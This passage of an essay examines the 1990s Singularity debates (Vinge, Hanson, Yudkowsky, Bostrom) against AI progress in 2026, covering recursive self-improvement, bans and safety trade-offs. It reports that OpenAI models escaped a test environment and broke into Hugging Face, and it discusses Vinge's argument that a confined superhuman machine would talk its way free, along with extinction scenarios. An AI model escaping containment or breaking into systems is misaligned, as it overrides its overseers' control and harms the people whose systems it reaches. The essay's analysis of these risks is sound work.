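Hanson's objection is easy to add. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before. After n doublings the machines think 2ⁿ times as fast but face a task kⁿ times as large, so the next doubling takes 2(k/2)ⁿ years. When k is less than 2, the times add up to

4/(2 − k) years.

With k = 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years. It rises to eight years with k = 1.5 and forty with k = 1.9. When k is exactly 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. Above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. Improvement can therefore keep accelerating even as it gets harder, as long as the difficulty grows more slowly than the ability to deal with it.

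Hanson asked the list whether anyone had figures on how many people were working on computer hardware. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later published some in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, that is an increase of about 15% per doubling, so k is roughly 1.15. Hanson was right that the work gets harder, but at that rate the total in Yudkowsky's example rises only from 4 years to 4.7.

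The example is more vulnerable to More's objection because it assumes that everything involved in making a better computer, including the factories and the tests, speeds up along with the designers. If building and testing each generation took at least six months however fast the designers thought, computer speed could double at most twice a year. It would never become infinite, but it could still increase about a thousandfold every five years.

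Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the trend that Yudkowsky attributed to "constant, unenhanced minds" included feedback. Sullivan agreed that machines would take over more of the thinking, but saw no reason why the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the example to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that the scenario was implausible, since nothing guaranteed that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have the same abilities as people. But he considered it pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His own forecast was that, given computing power equal to a brain's and a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a superhuman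 intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

### Where things stood in December 2026

By late 2026, machines were doing some kinds of intellectual work better than any person had. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

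A runaway depends less on mathematics than on whether AI can improve AI, and the evidence on that was mixed. Clark reports that AI systems write much of the code for AI research and increasingly check it too. Choosing what to try is a separate skill, which researchers call taste. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* explains that taste multiplies the effect of computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiments learns more from the same hardware. Better taste could therefore ease the bottleneck that More described.

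AI has done well on research problems where progress is easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes one example from January 2026, when an AI method called TTT-Discover sped up a piece of graphics-chip code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its version improved on the best human ones by more than 15%. The engineers who had set the task thought it used a similar strategy to the best humans but executed it better.

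AI did worse in other tests. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two trials in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors rejected their work. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the task was to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, as judged by experienced researchers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

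These results are compatible. With the AlphaFold code, someone had already set the goal, and running the program showed whether a change had helped. AI did worse when it had to settle an open question or judge whether an idea was worth pursuing. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* finds a similar pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had helped with four recent improvements, but people came up with the deeper ones, including a method called Muon that cut training time by 21%. If AI mostly finds the easier improvements, Hanson's objection applies to it with some force, though the field changes a lot in six months and the harder ones may not stay beyond AI's ability.

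The growth rates also bear on Sullivan's question. In the kind of runaway Yudkowsky describes, each doubling comes sooner than the last. METR's task lengths grew about eightfold from 2022 to 2023, tenfold the next year and ninefold the year after. This is extraordinarily fast, but the pace was roughly steady, so up to 2025 the growth was exponential rather than explosive. A steady pace does not rule out a later runaway, because until recently people did nearly all the research. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a roughly 30% chance that a major lab would report crossing a threshold for automated AI research by late 2027. Google DeepMind's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's own thresholds as not reached.

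OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argued that a language model cannot change itself while it runs, and that the one that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. Making a better model takes a new training run, which people must start. They also denied that machine and human intelligence lie on a single scale on which one could overtake the other.

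Their first point requires too much. Good's machine designs a better machine but does not have to rewrite itself as it works, and a model that did most of the work on its successor would be enough to start the process he described. That people still direct the training is a better reason to doubt Altman. The second point does not really count against Vinge, who by 2007 was describing minds that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". His description does not require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. It only requires the machine to be ahead on every dimension, and a model that is worse than researchers at judging research proposals does not meet that standard.

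Altman could still prove right about the timing if the change is gradual. Brooks predicted that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event", and Vinge said in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that in a soft takeoff people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended.

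## Could people survive it, or foresee what follows?

Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", but he did not think people could do much to stop or control that era. He considered banning superhuman machines, confining them and building rules into them, and he expected all three to fail.

Vinge wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Novelists such as Frank Herbert, in *Dune*, had imagined laws against thinking machines. Vinge thought a real law would only give the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation to someone who ignored the law.

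The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested physically confining superhuman machines or binding them with strict rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against confinement with the example of a fast-thinking prisoner whose advice eventually sets it free. This assumes that the keepers act on the machine's advice, but they would have little reason to build it otherwise.

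Vinge saw a different problem with rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbidding robots to harm people. He expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine. The disadvantage could be large, since a machine as fast as the prisoner in his example would lose more than a century of its own time whenever it waited an hour for a person to approve a decision.

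The argument applies best to rules that stop a machine from doing what it would otherwise do. A machine whose goals already matched its makers' would need fewer such rules. Vinge did not discuss that possibility at length in 1993, but it became central to the debate.

### What would happen to people?

Vinge thought the results could be "pretty bad" if no one could prevent or confine the Singularity. Human extinction was one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening, and he drew an analogy to the ways people treat animals. He expected a superhuman world to still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, inside devices or as components of larger minds. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might seem very human, but with a devotion to one task that would put them in a mental hospital today. Vinge thought these minds might be the closest things to humans left.

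Vinge found some hope in a rule he remembered I. J. Good proposing, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A powerful mind might have reason to follow this rule if it expected to meet a more powerful one. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said most of his friends did not believe it, because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

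He then imagined the best case, in which humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay unaltered are treated kindly, and people can live as long as the universe lasts. Even this troubled him, because a mind that never grew would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with its original self. If minds could also copy and merge parts of themselves, it would be unclear where one person ended and another began. Vinge concluded that such a world was too different to call good or evil, because those ideas assume separate and lasting minds.

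In a 1996 essay that he attached to his 1998 reply, Vinge offered a gentler picture of competition. Bacteria exchange genes across species, so traits that evolved in a losing strain can survive in the winners. Companies compete too, but few people die when one fails, and others can use its knowledge. He thought superhuman minds might compete in this way, joining together for a hard problem and later splitting up, perhaps into minds of human size. The comparison is less reassuring about individuals than about knowledge, because employees outlive a failed company by being separate from it, and a person who had merged with other minds might not be.

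### Would superhuman minds need us, or want what we have?

Several of the 1998 commentators thought people would keep more power than Vinge expected. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, predicted that most of humanity would take no part in the Singularity. The few who did would still need physical necessities, and would have to protect them against "outraged humanity". Vinge answered that they would soon have their own infrastructure, but that still leaves an early period in which ordinary people would have some leverage. How long it lasts depends on how soon machines can run mines, factories and power stations without human help.

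Michael Nielsen, a physicist, questioned whether superhuman machines would want to take over. He distinguished "dominant" AI, which seizes control of everything people care about controlling, from "limited" AI, which does not. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria could each be called the dominant species on Earth because they mostly do not compete for the same things.

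Vinge liked the comparison, and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might remain where people live. Other animals are a less reassuring example than bacteria. Humans have driven many species to extinction by using the land those species lived on, without wanting to rule them. A machine with no interest in politics could still need electricity and space.

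The Swedish transhumanist writer Anders Sandberg doubted that one group could get far enough ahead to control everyone else. The group would need technology that was practically unstoppable, even by hiding or infiltration. It would also have to detect and prevent every rival project, and be willing to use its power despite the risk of desperate counterattacks. The United States had not achieved this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg also argued that advanced projects need specialists in so many fields that a small group cannot lead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely was between a small nation and the whole world economy in size.

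The point about specialists is weaker for machines, since anyone who built one expert program could copy it and train the copies in other fields. People could also die out without anyone gaining control. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge described two countries with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to a few hours in which both take "very big chances". Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he considered "ever so much safer", but thought a hard takeoff more likely.

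### Would it share our values?

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend mainly on what the superintelligence valued. He argued that it would keep the values its creators gave it unless they made a serious mistake. He thought the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and choose a worthier goal reflected, at most, human psychology. A superintelligence's only goal could be to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that.

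The example is a good argument that intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals. The last remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because builders could produce a goal as strange as park benches by accident. The important question is therefore how easy it is to make a serious mistake, which Bostrom did not estimate in 1998.

Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view. In his comment on Vinge's essay, he wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that "if it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." He believed superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is truly good and achieving it. If they exterminated someone, he argued, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree. He admitted that this assumed morality is a matter of truth, and that if it is not, he could be "suicidally wrong".

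He therefore opposed giving an AI fixed goals. A machine told to serve humans might come to interpret "humans" to include robots, or "serve" to mean exterminate. He wanted every goal to rest on the machine's own reasoning, so that if the reasoning failed, the goals would collapse and the machine would stop. But a machine that reasons badly may not notice, and could end up with a new goal instead of none.

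### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Ten years later, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructed the argument that had led him to this position in 1997. Suppose there is a probability p that life has meaning, and that in this case building a superintelligence would improve the future by an amount D. If life has no meaning, nothing makes any difference. The expected gain is then

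p × D + (1 − p) × 0 = pD.

As long as p is above zero, its size doesn't affect whether the answer is positive or negative. Yudkowsky had concluded that he could ignore the possibility that life has no meaning and build the machine to find out what the meaning was.

The mistake was to assume that D was positive. Yudkowsky wrote that he had assumed any mind that worked out what it should do "would be bound by it". If a machine can know exactly what people value and still pursue something else, D could be hugely negative.

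Yudkowsky abandoned the project gradually. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) treated benevolence as something designers would have to produce, a large step away from his 1998 position, but he still expected to go ahead with the project.

Eliezer Yudkowsky fully reversed his position in late 2002, when he looked back at his earlier proposals and realised what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalled understanding for the first time that "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had compared himself with rival projects and found good reasons to hurry, but being the best project available would not have made his design work. "I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote. He decided he had to stop and say he did not yet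 know how to do it.

By 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build a superintelligence safely. That year, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares wrote that if any group builds one with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

Yudkowsky had thus accepted Bostrom's view that intelligence does not bring good values with it, while becoming far more pessimistic about avoiding a mistake. A reader of his 2008 essay asked how much his past errors had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. The question is reasonable, since he was about as certain in 1998 as he is now. But if he is wrong today, the error would do less harm, because a halt would delay the benefits of superintelligence, whereas acting on his earlier view could have killed everyone.

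### Can anyone foresee what follows?

This argument over values assumes that people can know something about the world after the Singularity. Bostrom pointed out that if they cannot, they have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because they have no idea what effect their actions will have. Vinge's own essay has a similar problem. He wrote that people are "the initiators", free to set initial conditions that make a better outcome more likely, much as a small push starts an avalanche. But people need some idea of what those conditions will lead to in order to choose them.

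Vinge's argument that people could not foresee what would follow the singularity rested mostly on an analogy, that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond goldfish. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language and can reason about kinds of minds they have never met, so they need not be similarly unable to understand superhuman minds. In *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), Hanson added that if superintelligence were as incomprehensible to us as we are to ants, it would suggest "a terrible failing" of the sciences of mind.

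Damien Sullivan based a similar objection on the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If people can work in this way, he argued, a superhuman mind differs from a human one as a new computer differs from an old one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. A person with enough time would then be able to understand any truth the superhuman mind could discover.

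But that might be a very long time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person checking one position a second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its work, and might find the right move without knowing why it was right. Understanding might come too late to help anyone plan. In a July 1998 post to the list, one subscriber who thought superintelligence would be understandable conceded that a detailed understanding might be obsolete by the time anyone reached it.

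Hal Finney questioned what the analogy with lower animals implies. Insects probably understand nothing, he wrote, but they behave as if they have a simple model of the world, and that model often works when applied to humans. Butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and lice and cockroaches thrive alongside us. People might likewise predict a few things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

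This shows that some things are predictable, but it offers little comfort about survival. A butterfly's instincts do not warn it that a farmer is about to plough up the meadow. Bostrom made the more useful point that people will create the first superintelligence and can influence its values, whereas goldfish had no such influence over us. He granted that even then it might be hard to work out what world would best satisfy a given value, or to imagine living in it.

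Nielsen showed that some limits can be predicted without knowing anything about the minds involved. Relativity gives strong reasons to think no one will ever send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts known since the 1920s. Such results rule out some futures, though Nielsen admitted they reveal little about politics or society.

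Yudkowsky complained during the discussion that "battling analogies" could never settle the matter, but Vinge did soften his position. He told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against him, and described a superhuman mind that people could partly imagine. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a human's, but it would draw on vast unconscious processing, giving it extraordinarily good intuition. This fitted his weaker claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, although Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word".

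In a message that Hanson forwarded on 19 September, Vinge still expected a change as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He also said that a person might not survive so much change as the same person, and compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo was, but it seems odd to say that the embryo was simply improved.

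Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge again called the other side of the Singularity unknowable. In the 2008 interview that Orban published, Vinge said he leaned more strongly than most people towards "not being able to see beyond", and he used the goldfish comparison again. He no longer thought he could defend the strong claim, but he continued to believe it.

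### Would a ban only hand the lead to others?

Vinge's claim about bans is easier to examine, because people are now proposing them. The halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want is one example. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

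Governments have not gone that far. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models, and one would also let it require limits on how fast capabilities grow. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency. The agreement would cover human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks, but it would not include a prohibition.

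No one has tested whether a ban would hold. Vinge's reasoning is strongest against a ban in one country. The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, so if American companies stopped alone, Chinese developers could soon take the lead. The G20 includes both countries, so an agreement there could in principle stop developers in both, which an American law cannot do.

A worldwide ban would also be easier to police than Vinge had reason to expect in 1993. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Enforcement would become harder over time, though, as better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

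The deeper disagreement is about whether winning the race is worth anything. If the first country to build a superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, every country is tempted to cheat on an agreement to stop. But if the machine kills everyone, including its builders, a government that understood this would have a strong reason to stop even if others did not. Vinge was therefore too quick to say that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat. His claim is more plausible if governments disagree about the danger, since one that believes it can control the machine will still want to be first.

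Readers of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* had the same dispute. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on safety first was unlikely to be the first to build one. Another reader replied that building it sooner was pointless without knowing that the plan led to a good outcome.

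### Do safety rules make AI weaker?

The evidence on Vinge's other claim is mixed. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3, an early language model, to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. The retrained model did worse on some standard tests, including translation, which they called an "alignment tax". They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. But customers do not always want the unrestricted product. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

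Some later results were less favourable. In 2025 Tiansheng Huang and colleagues found that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests made them worse at reasoning, an effect they called the "safety tax". The size of the loss depended on the training examples they used, so at least part of it came from the method.

All of these experiments measured fairly modest restrictions. Vinge was writing about rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe, and nobody yet knows how to write them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment despite having been through far more safety work than GPT-3.
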